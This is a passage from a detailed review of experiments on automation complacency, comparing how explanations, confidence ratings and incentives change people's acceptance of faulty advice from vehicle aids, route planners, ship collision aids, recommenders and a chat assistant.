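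The 6.09-second average also comes from few errors. Only 11 of the 20 people in the reason group made any incorrect acceptances, and together they made about 23, compared with about 65 in the no-explanation group. The average could also fall without anyone deciding faster. If a reason led some people to refuse a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted after hesitating, their slow acceptances would drop out of the average, leaving only those of people who decide quickly.

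The second experiment produced the opposite pattern. The reason group took about three seconds longer to accept faulty recommendations than to refuse them. Wright and colleagues inferred that these people had thought about the choice and got it wrong, which would make their acceptances errors of judgement rather than complacency. This interpretation is sensible, but the comparison involved only 12 people and was not statistically significant.

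Their interpretation of the reason-and-age group is weaker still. In the table above, this group took about as long to accept faulty recommendations as to refuse them, and the researchers saw this as a possible sign of complacency. Elsewhere in the same report, however, the average time for those acceptances is 15.70 seconds instead of 12.39, with a much larger spread. A few very slow decisions may have counted in one calculation and not the other. With the higher figure, the group was slower when it accepted, which was the pattern that counted as evidence against complacency in the reason group. (Some of the figures for the first experiment also vary between tables, but the reason group's 6.09 seconds does not, and it remains the shortest time for accepting.)

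Decision time would be only a rough measure of deliberation even if the figures were perfectly consistent. The clock started at RoboLeader's alert, when a participant might have been searching for a threat or answering a question from command, so some of the recorded time was spent finishing another task. It also included the time spent reading RoboLeader's message, which was considerably longer when it came with an explanation in the second experiment. A participant who already knew that the fog had cleared could have done all the necessary checking before the alert and refused the detour at once.

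### Why might the age of a report make people accept more?

The reason-and-age result is the most surprising in the first experiment. Wright chose the age of the information as an example of something a designer might provide but users might not know how to use in a decision. Participants learned that the number showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but the experimenters did not tell them how old was too old, or what to do when an old report conflicted with a newer message.

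Wright and colleagues argue that the number created ambiguity, which people dealt with by deferring to RoboLeader. They also attribute the effect to too much information, which began to "overwhelm" participants and left them less involved in the decision. Before the experiment, they had predicted that incorrect acceptances would increase, by analogy with the way performance improves and then declines as stress increases. Their correct prediction counts somewhat in their favor, but it does not show that either ambiguity or overload was the cause.

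The evidence is mostly against overload. The age added only a few characters to a short message. The reason-and-age group did not report more workload overall than the reason group. Its average frustration rating was 34.00 out of 100, compared with 48.50 for the reason group, and its average time pressure rating was 45.75, compared with 61.75. Neither difference met the strict threshold set for these comparisons, but people who felt overwhelmed should have given higher ratings.

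Wright and colleagues suggest that the lower time pressure might mean people had withdrawn from the route decisions. This has some support, because the reason-and-age group did significantly better than the reason group on questions about what the convoy had passed. Its members may have been paying more attention to the cameras and less to the route. But this would be a shift of attention by people who were coping well enough, rather than a sign of overload.

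Ambiguity is more plausible, although the researchers did not measure it directly or ask participants what they thought the age implied or how they had used it. The reason-and-age group did not seem to feel confused. They gave better usability ratings overall than the reason group, on a questionnaire that included a statement that the RoboLeader display was confusing. That isn't decisive, because the statement was only one of eight and people may not realise that they are misusing a number.

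A simpler possibility is that stating the report's age made RoboLeader more convincing. A message that a hazard report is one hour old sounds precise and fairly recent, and this group gave RoboLeader the highest trust ratings. In the fog example, the participant should give more weight to command's update because it arrived during a half-hour mission and is therefore newer than an hour-old report, but nobody had explained that reasoning. If this account is right, people should have accepted more faulty recommendations when the stated age was one hour than when it was six. Wright and colleagues report only the total for each person, so their results can't show whether this happened.

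The age did not affect everyone the same way. In the first experiment, twelve people made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them were in the reason-and-age group. Two others in that group accepted every faulty recommendation. This spread fits the researchers' suggestion that people differed in how they used the age, but a general effect of having too much to read would not easily explain it. In the second experiment, the reason-and-age group made more incorrect acceptances than the other two groups, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. An experiment could have tested the ambiguity explanation directly by telling some participants how to use the age and leaving others to work it out.

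## Why did explanations have the opposite effect in everyday route planning?

In the first convoy experiment, naming the hazard behind a route change cut incorrect acceptances by about two-thirds. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) adapted the convoy task to ordinary traffic maps. People who received explanations there accepted more faulty recommendations than people who did not, although the researchers had expected explanations to help again.

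The researchers wanted to study complacency in everyday decisions. Earlier experiments had mostly used settings such as aviation, where errors have serious consequences, the workload is heavy and operators need special training. Choosing a route on a map involves none of these, and many people already do it with a computer's help.

### Nineteen traffic maps

The researchers recruited 146 unpaid participants through social media and mailing lists. They excluded 14 of the 104 who finished, mostly for being unusually fast or slow. The remaining 90 had an average age of 34, and 92% had a driving licence. The online session, including questionnaires, took about 14 minutes on average.

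After one example, everyone worked through the same 19 maps in the same order. Each map showed two routes to a destination. A solid line marked the original route, and a dashed line marked an alternative that an AI supposedly recommended. Labels warned of disruptions that caused delays, and participants had to choose the faster route. There was no real AI, because the researchers had prepared all the advice in advance. The recommended route was better on 15 maps and worse on four, so the advice was 79% reliable, compared with about 67% in the convoy experiments.

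Participants knew the system was not perfect, but they never learned whether a choice was right. They had no second task and no time limit, although the instructions asked them to decide as quickly as possible.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive explanations with the recommendations. Each explanation named the disruption, such as a road closure, snowfall or an accident, and gave a reason for changing route, such as avoiding a traffic jam. The other participants saw only the map and the recommendation.

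On one of the faulty maps, the disruption is on neither route. The original route is shorter and nothing blocks it, so the recommended detour only wastes time. To discover this, a participant has to find the warning label and check whether the solid line passes through it. Someone who only notices that the map has a warning has no reason to doubt the advice.

Suppose the disruption is an accident. The explanation cites an accident and recommends the other route to avoid a traffic jam. There is an accident on the map, and accidents do cause jams, but the explanation omits the fact that this one is on a different road.

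Participants in the convoy experiments had to remember a message from command, but in the route-planning task all the evidence was on the screen, so an incorrect acceptance is fairly good evidence that the person did not check the map carefully. However, an accident can also slow traffic on nearby roads. A participant who saw that the accident was off the route might still have expected a jam on the route, especially after reading that the detour would avoid one. In that case, the participant would have checked the map, but the explanation would have changed how they interpreted it.

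### From a count to a pair of rates

Wright and colleagues counted each person's incorrect acceptances. Harbarth and colleagues converted the count into the percentage of faulty recommendations that a person followed, and compared it with the percentage of correct recommendations that the same person followed. They interpreted the possible combinations as follows:

| Correct advice | Faulty advice | Interpretation |
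|---|---|---|
| Mostly followed | Mostly followed | Complacency |
| Mostly followed | Mostly refused | A healthy level of monitoring |
| Mostly refused | Mostly refused | Mistrust, or resistance to being told what to do |
| Mostly refused | Mostly followed | Misunderstanding or ignoring the instructions |

The second rate separates careful people from those who refuse everything. It also helps identify people who misunderstood the task. For example, someone who confused the solid and dashed lines would tend to refuse correct advice and follow faulty advice. However, the researchers set no threshold for a "high" rate, and their main analysis compares group averages instead of sorting individuals into the four patterns.

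The rate for faulty advice is also coarse. Each person saw only four faulty maps, so a single lapse of attention changes their score by 25 percentage points, while a single mistake on a correct recommendation changes the rate for correct advice by less than seven. Harbarth and colleagues acknowledge that they had much less data on faulty advice, but they needed most recommendations to be right for the AI to seem trustworthy.

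### Worse at telling good advice from bad

Participants followed 80.1% of the correct recommendations and 46.1% of the faulty ones. The researchers took this gap as evidence that people understood the task. The median rate of incorrect acceptance was 25% (one faulty map) without explanations and 50% (two faulty maps) with them. The difference was statistically significant even in a test that used only the ranking of the scores, which suits such a coarse scale.

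There were so few faulty maps that a particularly misleading explanation on just one of them could have raised the median by 25 points.

Explanations did not simply make people more willing to accept advice. In the published graph, people with explanations followed about 25 percentage points more of the faulty recommendations but about five points fewer of the correct ones. Combining these differences with the overall averages, and assuming groups of similar size, gives approximate rates to compare with those from the first convoy experiment:

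| | Convoy: no explanation | Convoy: reason | Traffic maps: no explanation | Traffic maps: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice followed | 54% | 19% | about 34% | about 59% |
| Correct advice followed | 93% | 91% | about 83% | about 78% |

A person who followed every recommendation on the traffic maps would have made 15 correct choices out of 19. On these figures, people without explanations also averaged about 15. People with explanations averaged about 13, so they would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

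Harbarth and colleagues conclude that explanations made people less able to distinguish correct from faulty advice. They urge caution because the scores violated some assumptions of their main analysis. For future studies, they recommend signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish correct from faulty advice from their general tendency to accept it.

The effect of explanations also depended on how useful people considered the AI, which they rated in four questions after finishing the maps. Without explanations, these ratings had no clear relationship to how often people accepted faulty advice. With explanations, people who rated the AI as more useful accepted more faulty advice. The researchers had predicted that explanations would make people's expectations of the AI matter less.

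Because the questions came last, the ratings may partly have been a result of people's choices. A participant who had noticed several bad recommendations would probably rate the AI as less useful. But the same should have happened in the group without explanations, so this does not fully account for the pattern. (Explanations also lowered scores on a questionnaire about complacency potential, but neither of its two subscales correlated with how often people actually followed faulty advice.)

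### What the explanations helped people check

The explanations may have had opposite effects because they related differently to the errors. In the convoy's fog example, the stated reason could remind people of command's message that the fog had cleared.

The faulty recommendations on the traffic maps were wrong about where the disruption was. The type of disruption hardly mattered, since neither an accident nor snowfall on another road would block the original route. The explanation named the type but not the location, so a participant who checked it by looking for an accident on the map would find one and might feel reassured, even though the recommendation was wrong. To see the error, participants had to compare the label's position with the original route, which they could do just as well without an explanation.

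This would explain why a reason helped in the convoy and not on the maps, but not why it did harm. Information that is merely unhelpful should leave the number of incorrect acceptances unchanged. Harbarth and colleagues suggest three ways in which the explanations could have made matters worse:

- **Distraction.** Details about the type of disruption may have drawn attention away from its location. The explanation also appeared some distance from the map, so people had to divide their attention between them.
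- **Plausibility.** A concrete cause such as an accident may have made the situation seem more real and immediate, so that people saw less need to look for inconsistencies. Without that detail, people may have studied the map more carefully.
- **The mere presence of a reason.** People may follow advice more readily when any explanation accompanies it. In earlier research by Malin Eiband and colleagues, users trusted "placebic" explanations, which told them nothing they could not already infer, as well as real ones.

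The researchers call the first of these speculative because they did not measure mental effort, and they did not test the other two directly. None of the three alone explains why the results differed from the convoy's. RoboLeader's reasons were also concrete, appeared in a separate window from the map and went to people who had far more to do. If distraction, plausibility or the mere presence of a reason were enough to cause harm, the convoy group that received reasons should have done worse than the group without explanations.

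The accounts explain the results better together. An explanation may generally make advice somewhat more persuasive, but one that directs people to evidence against the advice may also help them refuse it. In the convoy, this help could have outweighed the added persuasiveness, while the traffic maps only made the advice more persuasive. The combined account does not easily explain why the convoy's reason-and-age group, which received the same checkable reasons, lost most of the benefit. Because the sizes of the two opposing effects are unknown, the account could fit almost any result, so it needs a direct test.

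### Differences between the participants and tasks

The people in the two experiments also had different reasons to pay attention. Convoy participants received long training and a reward, whereas map participants saw one example, received no reward and were told to be quick. Some may have welcomed an explanation that let them skip the map. The map task was also familiar, and Harbarth and colleagues suggest that people have learned to follow navigation systems without much thought because they usually have to watch the traffic.

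These differences cannot explain the results on their own. In the map experiment, people with and without explanations received the same instructions, were all unpaid and were equally familiar with navigation systems, yet they behaved differently. The setting could matter only by changing how explanations affect people. For example, a busy convoy supervisor might need a reminder of an earlier message, while someone with nothing else to do could find the error on the map without help.

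Without an explanation, people also did worse on faulty advice in the convoy experiment than in the traffic-map experiment, so the convoy experiment left more room for an explanation to help.

Participants with the traffic maps also followed nearly half of the faulty advice, even though they had no competing tasks. In Parasuraman's flight simulation, complacency appeared only when participants had other tasks to do. The participants with maps may not have been trying very hard, but the experiment did not measure effort.

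### When explanations help people refuse wrong advice

Other research more often resembles the map result than the convoy result, though the harm is usually smaller. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make AI more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. More careful checking was more promising. In one reviewed study, people selecting job applicants with an AI dashboard made more accurate decisions when they examined its recommendations more thoroughly, and warning them about possible errors led them to check more.

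In some experiments, explanations increased acceptance of advice largely regardless of whether it was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined AI advice that combined several kinds of input. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not reliable. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice, because their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between the two.

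*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar problem among people without experience of AI. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI disagreed and gave a written explanation, the inexperienced users usually switched, and they did so almost as often when the suggestion was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%).

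Harbarth and colleagues found that their explanations increased the acceptance of faulty advice without increasing the acceptance of correct advice. Their result may differ because of the type of error they used. An explanation that is true and plausible but leaves out the one fact that matters may make a mistake especially hard to notice.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that the content of an explanation matters. The study tested whether seeing the reasoning behind an AI's answer helps people judge if the answer is correct. Nineteen students evaluated answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments in total, too few to show real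 harm. The result suggests that the reasoning added little for students who could already check the answer themselves.

The researchers also used language models as judges. The reasoning greatly helped judges that were weak without it, raising accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% among models that had to answer immediately. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning is most useful when it provides information the judge would otherwise lack. In further tests with models as judges, adding outside information helped them catch errors, for instance by checking an answer against other attempts at the same problem or against an external source. Changing the style of the reasoning or expressing confidence more accurately did not help.

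This fits the contrast between the convoy and the traffic maps, but the analogy is limited because models acting as judges do not get bored or decide that checking is not worth the effort.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people look at the evidence behind an AI's verdicts in a fact-checking task. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict and a score for how certain the AI was. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Some also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

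People identified the documents as the most useful source of information whether or not they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but still turned to them when it seemed inadequate or flawed. An explanation can therefore partly replace checking, unless it seems suspicious. On the faulty traffic map, the explanation had no obvious flaw that would prompt people to return to the evidence.

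People who reported more trust in the AI also tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This could help explain why high expectations of the AI were associated with incorrect acceptances only when Harbarth and colleagues provided explanations. Participants with high expectations may have relied on the explanations when they were available, but without them had to use the map like everyone else. However, neither study randomly assigned participants' level of trust in the AI, so other differences between participants could be responsible.

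Links to sources are another way to support checking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that explanations can make people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources can help them reject wrong ones. Warren and colleagues point out that participants in one such experiment opened the sources only 22–28% of the time, and suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked, not from people reading them. The experimenters had selected accurate, high-quality sources, so the result may not hold for whatever sources an AI provides.

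An explanation may also help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. The AI was right half the time, and some participants saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers recorded how often people abandoned a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation.

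Explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer. People who found the reasoning clearer also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, both were associated with more switches to a wrong answer. Once the model accounted for trust and responsibility, greater clarity was associated with fewer wrong switches, but this effect was weaker, so greater clarity was associated with more wrong switches overall.

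This supports the idea that explanations have opposing effects, but it does not show that the explanations caused more errors. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making a wrong switch was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. The stronger results concern how clear people found the reasoning, and the experimenters did not assign perceived clarity at random.

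### An experiment to decide between the accounts

An experiment could separate the possible causes by varying the type of error and the content of the explanation within the same map task. On some faulty maps, the disruption would be on neither route, as in the map experiment. On others, it would appear on the original route, but an earlier message would have reported that it had cleared, as in the convoy. Participants would receive no explanation, the type of disruption, its exact location, or a sentence stating only that the other route is better.

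If the effect depends mainly on whether an explanation helps people check the advice, naming the type of disruption should help them reject advice based on a hazard that has cleared, and naming the location should help them reject advice based on a hazard on another road. If people simply respond to being given a reason, even the empty sentence should make them wrongly accept both kinds of advice more often.

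Distraction and plausibility are harder to separate, because both predict that a vivid description does more harm than an empty sentence. Printing the explanation beside the warning label would help distinguish them. This should reduce the harm if people make mistakes because they have to look back and forth between the text and the map, but it should make little difference if a vivid cause makes advice more believable. Giving half of the participants a second task would also show whether reminders become more useful as people get busier.

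The experiment would need more faulty maps. Tripling the set to 57 maps, 12 of them faulty, would keep the advice equally reliable and reduce each step in the score from 25 points to about eight. Showing each participant the maps in a different order would prevent a badly placed error from affecting everyone in the same way.

It should also record what people look at. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* used eye movements in the convoy task to investigate whether incorrect acceptances came from complacency or from processing the information incorrectly. A simpler method for the traffic maps would be to hide the warning labels until the participant clicked on them. If people opened fewer labels when given explanations, the explanations would be replacing verification. If they opened just as many but still accepted the detour, the explanations would be changing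 how they interpreted the labels.

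## How has the measure been adapted to other vehicles and other kinds of advice?

The tasks most similar to the convoy task put one person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant a mixed team of these vehicles and a software agent that proposed two plans for every mission. Plan A was the agent's recommendation and Plan B its second choice. Participants chose one of the two, so they refused the advice by picking Plan B, whereas refusing in the convoy task meant staying on the current road.

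Participants worked through three blocks of eight missions, and the agent recommended the wrong plan three times in each block. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes how participants could recognise a wrong plan. Before each mission, they received four messages, such as patrol reports or news from the commander, two of which were relevant to the choice. When the agent was wrong, it was because of outside information of this kind, so participants had to remember a message to spot the error, as in the convoy.

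The explanations grew from block to block. At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. At the next, they also saw how factors such as speed and coverage had influenced the recommendation. At the highest, the agent added what it was unsure of, for example that it did not know how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The figures in Bhaskara's review give these rates:

| What participants saw | Wrong plans accepted | Right plans accepted |
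|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45% | 76% |
| Plans and reasons | 33% | 87% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 19% | 89% |

With the uncertainty information, people accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, which is unusual in this literature. They got better at telling the plans apart, rather than becoming more suspicious or more agreeable in general. Bhaskara credits this information with making people question bad advice.

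Adding the age of the report had the opposite effect in the first convoy experiment. The results may differ because a statement about the uncertain effect of fog identifies a weak point in the plan, while the report's age in hours does not. An experiment with both additions in the same task could test this. Each block also had only three wrong plans, so one lapse changed a person's rate by 33 percentage points.

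### Misuse and disuse

Later studies often report two rates under the names misuse and disuse. *Misuse* is accepting wrong advice and *disuse* is refusing right advice, so they correspond to incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats with an aid that marked suspicious objects, writes them as formulas:

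- misuse = wrong calls accepted ÷ wrong calls seen
- disuse = 100% − (right calls accepted ÷ right calls seen)

The rate includes only calls the person saw, so it leaves out any call where they never looked at the part of the image that the aid had marked. This exclusion was unnecessary in the convoy, where everyone answered every recommendation.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) applied the two rates to unmanned vehicles on a much larger scale. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two vehicles to send to a search area. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied between missions, as did conditions on the way, such as rain. An aid called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

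The Recommender made calculation errors, either leaving out a condition on a vehicle's path or getting the size of a condition's effect wrong. The correct values were on the map and in a list of alerts, so participants could check everything without relying on memory. They had 25 seconds, and after each mission they learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

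The shorter explanation showed participants how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The longer one added bar graphs of how it had reached its recommendation, with a symbol above the bar for every condition it had included. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing. The experimenters also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions on which the advice was right, to stop participants from rejecting a plan as soon as they spotted any error.

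This looks like exactly the sort of explanation that should help people refuse wrong advice, because it exposes the error itself. In the everyday route-planning study, the explanation had left out the one fact that mattered. Yet the longer explanation made almost no difference to misuse. Among participants who saw no confidence ratings, wrong advice succeeded 28% of the time with the shorter explanation and 27% with the longer one. Disuse fell from 15% to 9%. (A mission on which the time ran out counted as an error, so a few of these failures may be slow decisions and not acceptances.)

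The explanation made people more accurate overall by persuading them to accept correct advice, but a count of incorrect acceptances alone would have shown no effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites earlier experiments with similar results, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021 in which fuller explanations led people to reject less of the wrong advice. The paper suggests that people may not read a detailed explanation carefully enough to validate the advice. The display may have encouraged this by also labelling one vehicle "better" on each factor and drawing a green border around its bar, which let someone in a hurry read the labels and skip the arithmetic.

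About half of the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. The ratings were accurate, and people clearly used them. They accepted 36% of the wrong advice that came with high confidence and 26% of the wrong advice that came with lower confidence. They also accepted more of the right advice when confidence was high. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the ratings had no overall effect.

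Pilots in a 2006 icing experiment had done better with confidence information. Their aid was right only a quarter of the time when its confidence was low, so always refusing low-confidence advice was a good strategy. The same strategy would have failed here because low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time.

In the 2024 study, participants did 20 practice missions by hand before using the Recommender. Those who later saw no confidence ratings chose the right vehicle 84% of the time in practice, while the Recommender was right 75% of the time, so on average the aid was less accurate than the people using it. With the Recommender, they chose correctly on about 82% of missions when they had the shorter explanation, close to their practice score, and on about 87% when they had the longer one.

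### Asking people what is wrong with the advice

A person can refuse a bad plan for a bad reason, or accept a good one by luck. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) addressed this problem using an earlier version of the same task. On each of 120 missions, the 193 participants chose a vehicle and stated whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They scored a correct acceptance only if they got both right.

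The Recommender was 90% reliable for some participants and 65% reliable for others. A mission counted as unreliable if any of the information was inaccurate, even if the recommended vehicle was still the better one, so the shares of wrong plans were lower than 10% and 35%, respectively.

With the less detailed explanation, people refused more good advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. A fuller explanation removed this difference but did not reduce misuse. Among people given the fuller explanation, those with the more reliable aid were less likely to refuse a wrong plan. This is what one would expect of complacency, since people who have met few errors check less, and explaining in detail how the aid works does not make them check more.

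The extra question could also separate two kinds of incorrect acceptance that the rate of correct rejection combines. People who accept a wrong plan and call the information accurate have missed the error, while those who accept it but call the information inaccurate were checking and found an error, but wrongly judged it harmless.

Asking people 120 times whether the information is accurate also reminds them 120 times to check it, so such an experiment probably underestimates how much the same people would misuse the automation if nobody asked.

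### Ships on a collision course

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship while another ship approached. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a wide or narrow turn in either direction. The simulation then ran for another six seconds, and the student received a score.

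The score combined how far apart the ships passed, how little the student departed from the original course, and whether the turn followed the collision rules. Under those rules, a ship that has to give way should normally turn right and pass behind the other. Caskade used the same three factors. Four of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong because they gave the opposite of the best direction. The students knew that it was imperfect but not how imperfect.

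Students followed 68% of the wrong recommendations and 72% of the right ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. No message contradicted Caskade, and no label on the map showed its mistake. To notice it, a student had to watch two moving ships and picture where each would be after a turn. If the ships were going to pass very close together, the better direction was hard to see. Many of these errors could therefore have come from students who looked carefully but could not tell which direction was better.

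Students followed 85% of the wrong recommendations in an earlier version of the experiment, which Wickens and others ran in 2020. Pharmer and colleagues note that the rate dropped to 68% in their version but do not explain why. Their main change was to make Caskade take the collision rules into account, which the 2020 version did not do, and the instructions told students so. This made students more willing to follow a correct recommendation to turn left, against the usual rule. The change alone gives them no obvious reason to refuse more of the wrong recommendations.

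The change may have worked in another way, by altering which recommendations were wrong. Students preferred turning right. In 2020 they followed 89% of the recommendations to do so, and in the new experiment they followed 82% of the correct right turns but 61% of the correct left turns. Once the rules counted towards the score, a right turn would have been the best choice more often, so the wrong recommendation would more often have been a left turn, which students tended to refuse anyway. Incorrect acceptances could then fall without students checking more. This is a guess, because the paper does not give the direction of the four wrong recommendations. With only four per student and different students in each experiment, part of the difference between the experiments may also be chance.

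A second experiment, with 56 students, doubled the number of wrong recommendations to eight out of 32 and concentrated them in the harder situations. Students now followed 57% of the wrong recommendations and 75% of the right ones. Half of the students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage, which made no significant difference. Students relied on the aid less when the problem was harder, following 81% of recommendations in the easiest situations and 64% in the hardest. The researchers had expected the opposite, and their explanation was that students noticed from their scores that Caskade did badly on hard problems.

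The figures for wrong recommendations in this experiment need some caution. The overall rate of 57% is higher than the rates for both left turns (46%) and right turns (54%), although it should lie between them. The distances are odder still, because the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart on average when students followed a wrong recommendation, but only about 21 pixels apart when they refused it. If those numbers are correct, following the "wrong" advice was safer than refusing it, yet it was counted as an incorrect acceptance.

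Students who learned the collision rules minutes earlier are also poor stand-ins for ship's officers. Pharmer and colleagues acknowledge that experts might use the aid differently. An officer with years of practice in turning right might quickly reject any recommended left turn, good or bad, in which case incorrect rejections would be the most important measure. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists several studies with expert participants and more realistic tasks, including a 2024 study of ship navigation by Van de Merwe and colleagues. These studies have generally found that explanations improve performance.

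### Films, lobsters and what people learn

Wrong advice is often harder to define in systems other than vehicles. In *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) studied two recommender systems with more than 1,000 people recruited online.

In the first study, 526 people had 12 minutes to pick films they would like to watch, using an ordinary film browser, a recommender or both. For some, the researchers added random noise to the recommender's predicted ratings, which shuffled its list. But a person may well enjoy a film picked from a shuffled list. No fact makes the choice an error, so incorrect acceptances can't be counted.

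In the second study, which had clearer right answers, 529 participants played a restaurant game with two simulated companions. Each diner ordered either a cheap hot dog or an expensive, more nutritious lobster, and the three split the bill equally. Players scored the nutrition of their dish divided by the price they paid, so the best order depended on how the companions responded to earlier orders. Moving the mouse over a panel called the Dining Guru showed a recommended dish, and random noise made the recommendations worse for some players. Players could also work out their own strategy from a display of earlier rounds.

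The researchers measured learning, although they could have counted how often players followed the Guru's bad recommendations. Participants took a test before and after each task, with questions such as which film genre had the highest ratings or what to order if companions always copied the player's last choice. The researchers were looking for what they called *knowledge complacency*, in which relying on an aid leaves people with less knowledge or with false beliefs.

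Average scores fell slightly in the film study, from 45.0% to 42.5%, and rose in the restaurant game, from 73.5% to 77.3%. In both, people learned most from the system with no explanations, no adjustable settings and no added errors. Adding any one of these three features lowered the change in scores by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, although the effect of explanations in the film study fell just short of significance. Rodriguez and colleagues had predicted that errors would make people learn more, presumably by making them think, but people learned less.

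This differs from complacency as insufficient checking. The researchers suggest that a horror fan who keeps adjusting the recommender may see mostly horror films and wrongly conclude that horror is the best-rated genre. That person has made the mistake despite looking at the system a great deal. Still, the studies measured something that a count of accepted errors would not include. A driver who follows a navigation system that is always right accepts no incorrect advice, but may still be unable to find the way when it stops working.

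### Wrong answers from a chat assistant

In all of the vehicle experiments, the advice appeared without people asking for it, whereas a chat assistant gives advice only when asked. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants choose whether to ask an AI in three experiments on what they call *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

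Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Checking this takes only a little arithmetic and no outside information.

A working chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, appeared beside each puzzle. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions controlled only its answer to the current puzzle. It randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident justification either way. It was therefore wrong about half the time, far more often than the aids in the ship and vehicle studies.

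In the first experiment, 238 people could use the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those who could use the assistant opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale.

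The figure of 79.8% applies only to puzzles on which people opened the chat, and they didn't open it on nearly half. Across all the puzzles for which the chat would have given a wrong answer, the share is about 42%. As with Bonsall's drivers, some of those people would have made the same choice without help, because Shaw and Nave chose the wrong answer that most tempts people. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm the wrong answers did.

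In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than those without a time limit, but followed wrong answers about as often after opening the chat (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). People who used the assistant once or never did equally well whether it had the right or wrong answer, as expected if the chat caused the difference in other participants' performance.

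For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 participants a reason to be careful. These people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed, after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |
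| Correct answers followed, after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on one puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people refused wrong answers, without making them refuse correct ones. Much of the original acceptance therefore did not come from a lack of ability. But it is unclear from the experiment which of the two helped. Payment gives people a reason to check, while feedback, such as losing 20 cents for trusting a wrong answer, also teaches them that the assistant is often wrong.

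The last row of the table shows that payment and feedback improved people's unaided work even more than their work with a wrong assistant. Without payment and feedback, people's accuracy with a wrong assistant was about 12 points lower than on the unaided puzzle, and the gap grew to about 19 points with them. (Each person had only one unaided puzzle, so the size of the gap is approximate.) People refused more wrong answers partly because they were solving more puzzles, and a wrong answer from the assistant still made them much less accurate than they could have been alone. Another 2026 paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, similarly reports that the effect in its title persists when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

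*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports Steven Shaw's argument that researchers should let people decide whether and how to consult a live assistant instead of showing them a ready-made "AI answer". This is closer to how people use such assistants, and it shows who chooses to ask. But the people who open the chat are self-selected and may be those who find the puzzle hard, so their acceptance rate cannot be generalized to everyone.

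### Why the rates do not form a ranking

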